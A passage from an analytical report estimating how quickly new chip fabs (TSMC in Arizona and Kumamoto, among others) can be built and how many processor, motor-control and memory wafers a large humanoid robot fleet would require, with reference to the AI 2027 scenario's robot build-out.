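| The US average in the 2010s | June 2029 |
| Wei's two to three years | December 2028 to December 2029 |
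| TSMC's 2 nm fabs in Taiwan | Around the end of 2029 |
| TSMC's second Arizona fab | Third quarter of 2031 |

The dates in the first two rows are probably too early, because most of the fabs in those averages were simpler. The date in the last row may be too late, since the second fab spent months waiting for machines and TSMC now has more reason to hurry. But the third fab, begun 19 months before the fifth, is due by the end of the decade, so the fifth will open before 2030 only if TSMC builds noticeably faster in Arizona than it has so far. It would reach full capacity one to two years after opening.

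New leading-edge supply before 2029 will therefore come mostly from fabs that were already under construction by the end of 2026. 张 reported that TSMC had nearly 25 projects under way around the world in October, including packaging plants. It plans to open a 3 nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027, the second Arizona fab a few months later, and two more 3 nm fabs in 2028, in Tainan and Japan. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC also expects its yearly output of 2 nm chips to double in 2027.

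Even one such fab can add a lot of computing. In 2022, TSMC expected its first two Arizona fabs to make more than 600,000 wafers a year when complete. If the first still makes the planned 240,000, the second would make about 360,000 wafers of 3 nm chips. At Patel's figure of 55,000 such wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for about 6.5 gigawatts of AI data centres a year, around a third of what the United States was adding in 2026. By Wei's rule, though, a fab that opens in the third quarter of 2027 won't reach full capacity until the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2029.

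The processors would also need packaging. In July 2026, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors taking some of the work. The first packaging plant in Arizona has only just reached early construction, so wafers from the second fab may have to be packaged elsewhere at first and could face a wait there.

Even TSMC doesn't know whether all this will be enough for AI companies. In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink because customers kept raising their orders. A robot maker looking for leading-edge processors in 2028 would compete with those customers for capacity at fabs that TSMC is building mainly to meet their demand.

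Wei's estimate implies a longer wait for the robot build-out in *AI 2027* than Blaschitz's 20 months. If construction of a leading-edge fab began in December 2027, when the scenario's superintelligence arrives, volume production would start between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030. A rush order could bring forward fabs that were already half built, as happened with the second Arizona fab, but only by months.

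## How long a mature-node fab takes, and TSMC's record in Japan

Mature-node fabs, which use older processes and make most of a robot's chips, take almost as long to build as leading-edge fabs. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, became famous in the industry for how quickly it was built, but it still took 32 months from ground-breaking to volume production.

### The first Kumamoto fab

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) invited TSMC to build in Japan in 2019, and talks became serious in early 2021. Taipei Times (2024) reported that TSMC's one condition was that Sony take part. Sony had made image sensors in the Kumamoto town of Kikuyo since 2001, and the town had set land aside in 2018 in case Sony wanted to expand. Sony asked to buy the land in July 2021. Most residents found out only months later that the factory would be TSMC's.

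TSMC (2021) announced the fab that November as a $7 billion plant making 45,000 wafers a month of 22 and 28 nm chips. (22 nm is a shrunken version of 28 nm, and the industry usually counts both as mature.) Three months later the car parts maker Denso bought a $350 million stake in JASM, the TSMC subsidiary that owns the fab, and TSMC added 12 and 16 nm chips to the plan, according to TSMC's *DENSO to Take Minority Stake in JASM* (2022). By June 2022, when METI approved the project, the plan had grown to $8.6 billion and 55,000 wafers a month. The government offered up to ¥476 billion on condition that the fab keep producing for at least ten years and try to raise output in a shortage.

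Builders broke ground in April 2022 and finished the building at the end of 2023. The opening ceremony was in February 2024, and volume production began that December, as TrendForce reported.

Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's 'Three' Speed Battle Secrets* presented the 28 months between the announcement and the opening ceremony as fast. Lin, in *Morris Chang: JASM will improve chip resiliency*, praised the 20 months of construction and mentioned Japan's average of 584 days. But that average runs until production starts, and by the same measure Kumamoto took about 970 days. The average includes many simpler fabs, so Kumamoto wasn't necessarily slow, but its speed was much less exceptional than the coverage suggested.

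### Where Kumamoto gained time on Arizona

Work on TSMC's first Arizona fab began in April 2021, according to WRAL TechWire's *How Japan is trying to rebuild its chip industry*. TSMC broke ground there 11 months after the announcement, compared with five months for its Kumamoto fab. Both fabs took about 20 months from ground-breaking to the installation of machines. Kumamoto then needed about 12 months to reach volume production, while Arizona needed 22 to 24.

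On-site construction went about as fast in Arizona as in Kumamoto, though most accounts of Kumamoto's speed concentrate on that stage. Kajima, the main contractor, hired some 7,000 workers from all over Japan. Recruiters offered ¥50,000 for a job that normally paid ¥30,000, and crews worked three shifts a day, reportedly stopping only for New Year's Day. JASM's president said in October 2022 that he expected to finish in a year and a half a building that usually takes two to three years. Night work may well have saved months compared with an ordinary Japanese project, but it can't explain much of the lead over Arizona. By 2023 the site had more workers than it could use, and one told reporters that he sometimes had nothing to do when he turned up.

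The contractor's experience probably helped in a similar way. Kajima had already built a fab for the memory maker Kioxia (Fortune, 2024). TSMC had experienced builders in Arizona too, because it brought in contractors from Taiwan (Patel, Lee and Koch, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, 2025).

The larger gap between the Kumamoto and Arizona projects came during machine installation. In Kumamoto, engineers worked almost continuously, in four shifts a day, and experienced TSMC staff from Taiwan led the work. TSMC sent as many as 400 people. Some Japanese workers found the instructions so demanding that they quit despite the pay, but the work stayed on schedule. TSMC attributed the delay in Arizona to a shortage of people with these skills.

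The simpler process must have helped at this stage as well. A 28 nm chip has fewer layers than a 4 nm chip, so the fab needs fewer kinds of machine and each test wafer is finished sooner. Neither fab had to perfect a new process, since TSMC had already made 4 nm chips in Taiwan for more than two years before the Arizona fab began making them. Skilled installers also shorten this stage, and two fabs are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

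The evidence that nearby suppliers saved time is weaker. JASM planned to buy its wafers mainly from Japanese companies and at least half its indirect materials locally, while most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers still had no plant in Arizona in late 2025. But suppliers can send materials by ship or plane, and TSMC has reached good yields in Arizona without those plants. Wang (2026), in *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion*, found that companies on Kyushu, Kumamoto's home island, had won only a limited share of the region's chip spending. Sony's help with water, electricity, engineers and permits probably saved more time.

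TSMC could start early because Japan's government acted quickly. Parliament passed the subsidy law in December 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, a month before TSMC broke ground. By contrast, SK Hynix announced a huge site at Yongin, South Korea, in February 2019, but problems with power and water had still kept it from starting on the factory five years later.

A country trying to build many fabs at once would have trouble repeating Kumamoto. Kumamoto's governor joked that almost every crane in Japan had gone to the site, and workers came from as far away as Hokkaido and Okinawa. A second project of the same size would have had to compete for the same cranes and workers.

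### A fab that opened on time and stayed half empty

TSMC finished the first fab as planned, but customers didn't order enough chips to fill it. In March 2025, TechNode (2025) quoted a chip executive saying that use of the plant was "well below expectations" because makers of cars, consumer electronics and industrial equipment were buying little. TSMC put off the 12 and 16 nm lines until 2026.

The fab ran at about 50% of capacity in the first half of 2025, and TSMC's share of JASM's losses was NT$4.52 billion, or roughly $140 million. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Delivers 2Q25 Investment Income; as Kumamoto Fab Struggles with Losses* (2025) attributes this to fierce competition in mature nodes. Apple, AMD and others had booked all of the first Arizona fab's capacity. TSMC made more money in Arizona than in Japan because customers wanted the chips Arizona made, even though the Arizona project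 had gone badly and the Japanese one had gone well.

Demand from carmakers and other specialty customers still looked weaker than expected in February 2026, according to Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy*. Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) reported that in October METI approved a revised plan that drops the 12 and 16 nm chips and cuts the fab's capacity to 45,000 wafers a month. That is the capacity TSMC first announced in 2021.

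### The second Kumamoto fab

TSMC has changed its plans for the neighbouring fab much more.

| Date of plan | Chips | Wafers a month | First output |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6, 12 and 40 nm | 63,000 | Last quarter of 2027 |
| October 2025 | 6 nm | – | By the end of 2027 |
| March 2026 | 3 nm | 15,000 | 2028 |
| October 2026 | 3 nm | 6,000 in the first stage | December 2028 |

METI approved the first plan for the fab with a subsidy of up to ¥732 billion. Under that plan, the fab would have cost $13.9 billion and been completed in December 2029, two years after its first shipment. TSMC planned to start construction by the end of 2024, but postponed it to early 2025, then to later that year, and began in October 2025.

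TSMC and the press gave several reasons for the delay. TSMC's C.C. Wei blamed traffic around the site. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Delays Kumamoto 2nd Fab Launch to 2029* (2025) cited Wall Street Journal sources who said TSMC was putting its American fabs first because of US tariff policy, and a Taiwanese newspaper that pointed to weak demand from Sony and Denso. TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto Fab 2 Reportedly Delayed Again Amid Weak Auto Demand* (2025) reported that the Japanese broadcaster NHK had heard TSMC wanted to make more advanced chips there. Traffic was a nuisance in Kikuyo, but it seems unlikely to have delayed the fab by ten months if customers had been waiting for its chips.

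NHK's explanation looks better in hindsight. In February 2026, four months into construction, Wei told Japan's prime minister that the fab would make 3 nm chips to meet demand from AI. The reported cost rose to $17 billion. Focus Taiwan reported that the prime minister mentioned robots as one use for such chips. But Culpium expected most of the wafers to be sent to Taiwan and packaged as Nvidia, AMD or Apple chips.

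The fab was still under construction in late 2026. A magnitude 7 earthquake struck Kumamoto on 28 July, and builders returned to work the next day, according to Chen's *TSMC: JASM utilities back to normal* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reported that the first fab had fully recovered within a week.

The second fab should now start production 12 to 14 months later than TSMC first planned. Ten of those months come from starting construction late, and the other two to four from the extra time TSMC now allows for construction, which is reasonable for a 3 nm fab. The October 2025 schedule was probably already out of date, because it allowed only 26 months for a harder fab than the first one. If that schedule was accurate, the change of node caused the whole year's delay. Either way, TSMC's decisions caused nearly all of the delay, so Kumamoto's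 second fab is poor evidence that fabs are slow to build, though it shows how readily an owner will postpone one.

TSMC's plans in Japan have also shifted from mature-node capacity toward AI. METI had approved 118,000 wafers a month for the two fabs together, but the plans it approved in October 2026 total 51,000. The original plan included 40 nm chips, which would have been useful for motor control, while the new first stage of the second fab includes only 3 nm. TSMC may expand that fab if Japan gives it more money.

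### Mature-node fabs elsewhere

Three projects in other countries give a wider range of construction times. Texas Instruments, which makes power, sensor and other analogue chips, built a fab in Sherman, Texas. TSMC is building one in Dresden, Germany, with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, and the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong has added a second fab in Wuxi. The dates come from the companies.

| Fab | Nodes | Announced | Ground-breaking | First production | Months from ground-breaking |
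|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, first fab | 22 and 28 nm | November 2021 | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
| Sherman, first fab | 45 to 130 nm | November 2021 | May 2022 | December 2025 | 43 |
| Dresden | 12 to 28 nm | August 2023 | August 2024 | Target: end of 2027 | About 40 |
| Wuxi, second fab | 40 to 65 nm | January 2023 | June 2023 | December 2024 (first wafers) | 17 |

Sherman makes the simplest chips of the four fabs and took the longest, about as long as TSMC's 4 nm fab in Arizona. Texas Instruments met its schedule, since it had always aimed for 2025. It was also in no great hurry, because chip sales were weak during construction, and it told investors in 2024 that it would adjust its spending to demand. Dresden had reached only the building shell by December 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, so TSMC has two years to finish the rest if it is to meet its target.

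Hua Hong's Wuxi fab is the clearest sign that a mature-node fab can be built much faster. Its 17 months run only to first wafers, which come before volume production, so the figure isn't fully comparable with the others. Even with another six months, it would have taken nine months less than Kumamoto. Hua Hong was building beside its own working fab, and Chinese contractors had recently done far more of this work than contractors in any other country.

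If builders started a mature-node fab in December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*, it would reach volume production in August 2030 at Kumamoto's pace, or produce its first wafers in May 2029 at Wuxi's. Both dates are too late for the scenario's robot build-out in 2028.

### Qualifying chips for cars, machines and robots

Carmakers generally ask that a new fab's integrated circuits pass AEC-Q100, a set of reliability stress tests maintained by the Automotive Electronics Council, an industry group. A related standard, AEC-Q101, covers single components such as power transistors.

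In the longest tests, the maker runs chips at high voltage and about 125 °C for 1,000 hours. Some other samples spend 1,000 hours in hot, damp air (or about four days in a harsher version), while others go through up to 1,000 temperature swings between roughly −55 and 150 °C. The maker must also check a much larger sample for early failures and test whether static electricity damages the chip.

The 1,000-hour operating test usually takes 77 chips from each of three production lots, and none of the 231 may fail. If 1% of chips were bad, the chance of all 231 passing would be 0.99^231, or just under 10%. A clean result gives 90% confidence that the failure rate in the test is below 1%. Carmakers want no more than a few failures per million, which a test of this size can't demonstrate, so they also rely on the fab's record and on keeping the process unchanged.

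This is why a carmaker can't quickly move a chip from one fab to another. Under AEC-Q100, moving production to a different site means repeating many of the tests, even if the design stays the same. The three lots take weeks or months to pass through the new fab, and packaging and testing take several more. The carmaker then has to approve the new version. Moving to another company's fab usually takes even longer, because its transistors behave differently and engineers have to redo part of the design.

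Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, engineers must also show how a chip that controls brakes or steering could fail and how the car would detect the failure. A change of fab can alter the chip's failure rates, so they have to reconsider the evidence. If the chip is for a car already on sale, the maker may also have to repeat tests on the complete brake or steering unit.

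Chips for industrial machines go through similar tests, often over a narrower temperature range. The usual operating test still lasts 1,000 hours, so most of the time saved by choosing industrial-grade chips comes from simpler customer approval rather than shorter testing.

Robot makers don't have to use car-grade chips. Industrial robots must meet the safety standard ISO 10218, which sets reliability requirements for functions such as the emergency stop, but most motor drivers and sensors aren't involved in those functions. But a humanoid can fall on someone if it loses power, so its balance controller may count as safety equipment. ISO has been working on a separate standard for robots that have to balance actively. Until buyers and insurers decide what they will accept, a robot company can avoid much of this uncertainty by buying chips that have already passed car tests, as many now do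 for their controllers.

In a rapid build-out, qualification would therefore matter most once robot makers had used up the existing approved chips. A company might accept more failures in a warehouse robot than in a car and replace the broken boards, but it couldn't safely do that with the parts that stop a robot from hitting people.

### Why companies hesitate to build

New mature-node fabs have to compete with old ones whose owners have already paid for the machines. Under the 2022 plan, the first Kumamoto fab would cost $8.6 billion and make 660,000 wafers a year. If TSMC spreads that cost over five years, as it does with most of its machines, it comes to about $2,600 per wafer before silicon, power and staff. CSET estimated in 2020 that TSMC charged around $2,900 for a 28 nm wafer and $17,000 for a 5 nm one.

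At half capacity, the cost doubles to $5,200 a wafer. If the government pays half, as Japan roughly did, the cost falls back to $2,600. With the subsidy, a half-empty Kumamoto fab therefore costs no more per wafer than a full one without it, but that still leaves little profit. Japan's programme allows grants of up to half the cost, according to NEDO, the agency that pays them.

Some mature-node chipmakers save money by buying used machines from fabs that are closing or upgrading. The supply of used machines is limited, so a company equipping several fabs at once will soon have to order new ones. Texas Instruments is in a better position because it sells its own chips at higher margins, and many of them stay on sale for years, so it can build up stock in a slump. A contract manufacturer like TSMC can't do that because it makes chips to order.

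Owners are also afraid of finishing a fab just as demand falls, and several in Japan have recently had a fab ready, or nearly ready, before they had enough customers for it. Renesas reopened a factory at Kofu in 2024, nine years after closing it, but postponed full production of power chips because electric car sales were weak. Sanken delayed production by at least two years, according to SemiMedia, and Sony's new image-sensor plant in Nagasaki had unused space. Kioxia finished a memory fab in July 2024 and waited more than a year to start it.

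A shortage can cost the rest of the economy far more than a spare fab would. Patel and colleagues cite a US government estimate that the 2021 shortage, mostly of mature chips, cost $240 billion, nearly 30 times the planned cost of the first Kumamoto fab. But a chipmaker that keeps spare capacity pays for it every year and receives only a small part of what its customers save, so without subsidies companies will tend to build too little.

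GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker that specialises in older nodes, expects robots and other AI-controlled machines to increase demand greatly over the next five years. It has prepared partly by buying smaller companies for their technology and factories, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board. Buying existing factories gives GlobalFoundries more capacity but doesn't increase the world's supply.

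Robot companies could encourage new fabs by committing money before construction starts. Sony and TSMC were discussing such an arrangement in August 2026 for a ¥1 trillion image-sensor fab in Kumamoto, according to AutoTechInsight's *Sony and TSMC discuss ¥1 trillion investment in planned Kumamoto chip factory*. Sony would own 60% of it, and production could begin as early as 2029. But owning shares in a fab doesn't guarantee it orders, and the first Kumamoto fab ran half empty even though Sony and Denso had together invested about $850 million in it. A chipmaker would probably want robot companies to promise to pay for a fixed number of wafers even if their robots didn't sell.

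## How many chips a large robot fleet would need

The years it takes to open a new fab would delay a robot build-out only if the robots needed more chips than existing fabs can spare. The onboard processors for ten million humanoids a year would use less than 1% of the world's leading-edge wafers. The robots would strain memory supply more, and possibly data centres, depending on how much of their computing happens there.

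### The chips in one robot

A humanoid typically contains 1,000 to 2,000 chips, about ten times as many as an industrial robot, according to *How Many Chips Does It Take to Build a Humanoid Robot?* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao, an analyst at the market research firm Interact Analysis, estimates that chips made up about 10% of the cost of a humanoid's parts in 2025 and expects the share to reach 21.3% by 2031. For industrial robots, the share hardly changes, from about 8% to 8.3%. Xiao attributes the increase in humanoids to more AI computing, more sensors and backup circuits for safety. Cheaper motors and gears would also raise the share, even if the chips stayed the same.

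Xiao doesn't break the total down by type, but most of the chips must be in the joints. STMicroelectronics' *Humanoid robots* describes about forty joints, each with its own controller, driver and position feedback, while McKinsey counted 78 powered joints in Tesla's Optimus. The usual three-phase motor needs six power transistors. Each joint also needs a controller, a driver, two position sensors and about five chips for measuring current, supplying power and communicating with the rest of the robot, which brings the total to about 15 per joint. The table uses that figure for robots with 40 to 78 joints, and the other rows are rough estimates.

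| Kind of chip | Usual node | Number per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | 5 nm or newer | 1–2 |
| Memory and storage | Memory makers' own processes | 10–20 |
| Joint controllers | 28–90 nm | 40–78 |
| Power transistors in joints | Above 100 nm | 240–468 |
| Drivers, current sensors, power supply and network chips in joints | Mostly 90 nm and above | 240–468 |
| Position sensors in joints | Mostly above 100 nm | 80–156 |
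| Cameras, balance sensors, battery and other chips | Mostly 40 nm and above | 50–150 |

That comes to roughly 660–1,340 chips. Xiao's higher figures may include touch sensors and small parts such as protective diodes. Designers can also save some chips. In one robotic hand that STMicroelectronics worked on, a single controller coordinates five joints.

Chipmakers' estimates confirm that most of these parts are cheap. Infineon, a German maker of power and control chips, expects a humanoid to contain about $500 of the kinds of chips it sells, excluding the main AI processors, according to All About Industries' *How Infineon powers the joints of humanoid robots with GaN*. STMicroelectronics estimates about $600. For 1,500 chips, that averages 33–40 cents each, around half the world average of 74 cents in Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*. If a robot's parts cost $30,000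 and chips made up 10% of that, about $2,400 would be left for the processor and memory.

### Current robot processors

Many humanoid makers buy Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a small computer module with a processor and memory on one board. Nvidia doesn't publish the size of the processor's die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer. *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), puts it at about 400 square millimetres.

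Tesla's next processor, AI5, measures roughly half a reticle, according to *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Tom's Hardware). A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can pattern in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres, so AI5 is around 430 square millimetres. The table gives peak speed in trillions of low-precision operations per second.

| Processor | Manufacturer | Die size | Memory | Peak speed | Power |
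|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor T5000 | TSMC, 4 nm | About 400 mm² | 128 GB | 2,070 | 40–130 W |
| Jetson Thor T4000 | TSMC, 4 nm | – | 64 GB | 1,200 | 40–90 W |
| Jetson T3000 (due early 2027) | – | – | 32 GB | 865 | About half the T5000's |
| Jetson T2000 (due early 2027) | – | – | 16 GB | 400 | – |
| Tesla AI5 | TSMC, and Samsung (2 nm class) | About 430 mm² | 144 GB | About 2,500 | – |

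The Thor T5000 and T4000 specifications come from Pathak's *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series* (2025). The T5000 reaches its peak speed only when it can skip some of the zeros in a model. Without that shortcut, its peak speed halves to 1,035. AI5's speed and memory are expected figures from Wccftech's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures*. AI6 should be twice as fast and use a newer kind of memory, according to Wccftech's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil*.

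The two companies' dies are almost the same size, so the wafer calculation doesn't depend much on which of them wins the market. Memory varies far more, from 16 to 144 GB.

### Wafers for onboard processors

The number of dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately

πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that would hang over the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and Thor's 400 mm², the formula gives 177 − 33, or about 143 after rounding. At a yield of 80%, about 115 of them work. AI5's larger die gives about 106.

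The next table shows how many wafers a month robot makers would need at different production rates. The last column covers robots with two processors. According to the financial news site Parameter, Morgan Stanley assumed two per robot when it estimated that ten million Optimus robots a year would need 20 million processors, about six times as many as Tesla now uses in its cars.

| Robots a year | One Thor each | One AI5 each | Two AI5s each |
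|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7,300 | 7,900 | 15,800 |
| 100 million | 73,000 | 79,000 | 158,000 |
| 1 billion | 730,000 | 790,000 | 1.58 million |

Building ten million robots a year with one AI5 chip each would take about 40% of the 20,000 wafers a month planned for TSMC's first Arizona fab, and building a billion a year would take 39 such fabs. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's supply-chain association, forecast world capacity at 7 nm and below at 1.16 million wafers a month in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028. Ten million robots a year would use about 0.7% of the 2026 capacity, and a billion would use 68%. With two AI5 chips each, a billion robots a year would need more than the capacity forecast for 2028.

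A lower yield doesn't change the conclusion much. If only half the AI5 dies worked, as might happen on a new process, ten million robots would need 12,600 wafers a month instead of 7,900.

Tesla designed its AI5 chip for specific processes at TSMC and Samsung, so not every leading-edge factory can make it. SEMI expected capacity at 2 nm and below to grow from less than 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2028. If every robot needed one AI5-sized chip made at 2 nm or below, building about 64 million robots a year would use a tenth of the 2028 capacity.

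Chiam and colleagues reached a similar result for 2030. A million Jetson chips would take about 10,000 wafers that year, which they consider negligible next to the number needed for data-centre processors. They expect supply to tighten only when robots need tens of millions of chips a year, well after 2030. They still think Nvidia has little reason to give robots priority, because its gross margin is in the mid-to-high 70s per cent on data-centre processors and in the mid-60s on Jetson. The previous Jetson was made on Samsung's 8 nm line, where it didn't compete with Nvidia's data-centre chips. Its successor, Thor, uses the same TSMC node as the Blackwell data-centre processor, and later Jetson chips will probably share lines with later data-centre processors.

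The number of wafers needed also depends on whether a billion robots is one year's production or the whole fleet. Terafab's stated goal is a billion Optimus robots. Building them over ten years, with one AI5 chip in each, would take 79,000 wafers a month, a tenth of the figure in the table, plus any needed for replacements.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Musk has promised Terafab will start at 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reach a million, about 70% of TSMC's present output. A million wafers a month would yield about 1.3 billion AI5-sized processors a year. Musk wants to use 80% of production for computing in space, which would leave enough for about 250 million robots a year with one processor each. The promised output of 100–200 billion chips a year can't refer mainly to AI5-sized processors, because a million wafers a month would provide only 4–8 square millimetres per chip.

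### Motor, power and sensor chips

At 1,500 chips each, building ten million robots a year would take 15 billion chips, nearly all of them from mature nodes. Deloitte estimates that the industry sold 1.05 trillion chips in 2025, so the robots would use about 1.4% of that total. Building a billion robots a year would take 1.5 trillion chips, more than the whole industry sold in 2025.

Integrated circuits make up roughly a third of the world total. The rest includes single transistors, diodes and LEDs. A robot's chips also include many single transistors, so comparing the totals is fair, but the comparison may overstate the supply of controllers and drivers.

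Production of cheap chips can also rise quickly when there is spare capacity. Unit sales rose about 10% from 2024 to 2025, or by roughly 95 billion chips, enough for more than 60 million robots. Part of that increase came from fabs that had been running below capacity, and that spare capacity can be used only once. Building new fabs is slower. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) projects that total chip capacity will grow by 5% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. Five per cent of 2025 sales would supply about 35 million robots a year.

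Counting wafers is harder because chip sizes vary widely. Silicon makers shipped 12,973 million square inches of wafers in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), which is about 8 square millimetres for each chip sold. That average includes large processors and memory, so a robot's motor and sensor chips are probably smaller. Their price is another reason to think so. If all 1,500 chips measured 10 square millimetres, one robot would need 22% of a wafer. At the $2,900 CSET estimated for a 28 nm wafer, the silicon alone would cost more than $600, as much as STMicroelectronics expects the finished chips to sell for.

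| Average chip size | Wafers a month for 10 million robots a year |
|---|---|
| 2 mm² | 36,000 |
| 4 mm² | 72,000 |
| 8 mm² | 145,000 |

These figures ignore faulty chips. The cheap chips would take 5 to 18 times as many wafers as the main processors. If each cheap chip measured 4 square millimetres, they would fill about one and a half fabs the size of TSMC's first in Kumamoto. That is still a small part of the industry. SEMI expects capacity for 300 mm wafers alone to reach 11.1 million a month in 2028, and many power and sensor chips come from older fabs that use smaller wafers.

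High total chip production doesn't guarantee enough of every type of chip. EMSNow's *Global Semiconductor Sales, Units Shipped Reach All-Time Highs in 2021* reported that the industry shipped a record 1.15 trillion units that year, during a global shortage. A robot maker could similarly run short of one type of position sensor or motor driver, especially if only one supplier had passed its tests. Using several interchangeable parts would reduce the risk, but the maker would have to design and test more versions of the same circuit board.

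### Memory

Memory becomes scarce at a lower level of robot production. Nvidia has doubled the memory in its top robot computer with each generation, from 32 GB in Xavier to 64 GB in Orin and 128 GB in Thor. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects humanoids and driverless cars to need about 300 GB each, according to PC Gamer's *Forget about PCs or LLMs*. Micron sells memory, so it has an interest in high forecasts, but Tesla's AI5 already has almost half that much memory.

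If a 2 GB memory chip measures 45 square millimetres, roughly the size current processes produce, and 80% of the chips work, a wafer yields about 2,350 GB of usable memory. That is enough for 18 robots with 128 GB each. At that capacity, making ten million robots a year would take about 45,000 memory wafers a month, around six times as many wafers as their processors would require. It would take 106,000 a month with 300 GB per robot, and 11,000 with 32 GB.

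Reliable figures for world memory capacity are hard to find. CrispIdea's *Semiconductors in 2026* gives rough estimates of 550,000–600,000 wafers for SK Hynix and 350,000–400,000 for Micron, apparently per month. If Samsung has about as much working-memory capacity as SK Hynix, the three together make around 1.5 million wafers a month. Ten million robots would take 3% of a year's output with 128 GB each, or 7% with 300 GB each.

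Three per cent would be easy to find in a normal market, but memory is already in very short supply. Deloitte expected memory sales of about $200 billion in 2026. By August, Gartner (2026), a market research firm, was forecasting $837 billion. Memory makers can't have quadrupled their output in a year, so most of the difference must come from higher prices. Chiam and colleagues report that high-bandwidth memory for AI processors is taking up most of the growth in wafer capacity, which leaves less for the ordinary low-power memory that robots use.

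By Patel's figures, ten million robots with 128 GB of memory each would use as many memory wafers as about three one-gigawatt data centres, but only as many processor wafers as one and a half of these data centres.

Robot makers have already started to economise on memory. Nvidia says the T3000, which has a quarter of the T5000's memory, runs language and robot models at similar speeds, and markets it as a way to cut costs while memory is expensive. The humanoid makers UBTECH and Agile Robots cut their memory use by up to 15 GB by improving their software, and moved from a 64 GB module to a 32 GB one. A shortage may therefore lead to robots with smaller models before it stops factories from making robots.

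### Onboard or in a data centre

Robot makers could save processors and memory with the split Patel described, where a data centre does the planning and a smaller model on the robot controls its movements. The robot can follow its last plan while it waits for the next, but the smaller model has to run on the robot because it sends commands to the motors hundreds of times a second.

Figure, an American humanoid maker, runs its whole model on the robot, while Physical Intelligence, which develops robot models, runs its 5-billion-parameter π0.7 on one H100 in a server. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, predicts a short video of what will happen next and works out the robot's movements from it. To update about seven times a second, it originally needed two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre processors, which together have about 20 times the computing power of a Thor.

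Chiam and colleagues argue that more general robots will push companies towards doing the robots' computing in data centres. Thor has about a fourteenth of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, but the B300 draws more than a kilowatt and needs liquid cooling. A humanoid stores about 2 kWh and uses a few hundred watts in normal movement. By their figures, a processor like the B300 would empty the battery in more than an hour, not in minutes as they write, but that is still too short for a working robot. A robot that used a data centre would need only 20–30 W for cameras, a small processor and a wireless link.

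They also estimate that a shared data-centre processor uses less leading-edge silicon than putting a Thor in every robot once the processor serves more than about seven robots. For memory, the break-even point is about five robots.

They then tested how many robots one B300 could serve with DreamZero. Each answer gives a robot its next 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot stalls if the next answer takes longer than that. One B300 could handle at most seven robots. With seven taking turns, 99% of answers arrived within 1.16 seconds, and none came too late. The test assumed a processor close to the robots, with a round-trip network delay of 10 milliseconds. It also used a faster version of DreamZero without the retraining meant to go with it, and didn't check whether robots would still do their tasks well.

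Seven robots is also the break-even point for leading-edge silicon, so moving DreamZero to a data centre would save some memory but almost no processor wafers. The stronger reason to move it is that Thor can't run it fast enough. Savings should be larger for models such as π0, which can process requests from several robots together. DreamZero can't gain from this because a single request already keeps the processor fully busy.

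### Measurements on real robots

In *Offload or Overload* (March 2026), Pohland of UC Berkeley and Foukas and others at Microsoft tested both arrangements on three fairly small robots. They compared Jetson computers, which are suitable for robots, against nearby servers and a cloud server that used an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor from 2020. The robots' tasks included mapping a laboratory, avoiding a hidden obstacle and passing a roll of tape from one robot arm to the other.

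The models a robot needs to map, plan, move about and handle objects used about 50 GB of memory in total, not counting DreamZero, which used more than 120 GB. The 32 GB version of Orin therefore couldn't hold them all at once, and swapping them in and out would take many seconds.

In the tape task, π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded in 80% of attempts on both Thor and the A100, but in only 30% on Orin. Orin took 440 milliseconds to produce each set of movements, compared with 144 for Thor and 60 for the A100. With Orin, the arms ran out of instructions between sets and moved in jerks, so they dropped the tape or failed to grasp it. Thor was good enough for π0.5, but not for DreamZero. DreamZero needs each step to take less than a second, and a step took 19 seconds on Thor and six on the A100.

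Robots run longer on a battery when a data centre does most of their computing. Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, has a 216 Wh battery and uses about 30 W for its motors and sensors. With a 6 W computer that only sends data, it would run for six hours. A large onboard computer such as Thor drained batteries up to 160% faster, which would cut the running time to little more than two hours. The effect would be much smaller on a humanoid. If one used 300 W to move, replacing a 25 W wireless board with a 100 W processor would cut its running time by about a fifth.

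On a nearby desktop-sized server, a variable network delay averaging 10 milliseconds in each direction reduced success in the tape task from 80% to 70%. Each test had twenty attempts, so the drop represents only two more failures and is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The faster A100 restored the rate to 80%.

Bandwidth may be harder to solve. Three cameras sending uncompressed-quality video used about 100 megabits per second, and tens of robots could fill a local network. Compression cut this to between 6.5 and 12 megabits per second, but Pohland and colleagues found that compressing the images could reduce accuracy by nearly 20%. Chiam and colleagues think better cameras and compression designed for AI models would help. A robot would still need enough onboard computing to stop safely when the connection failed.

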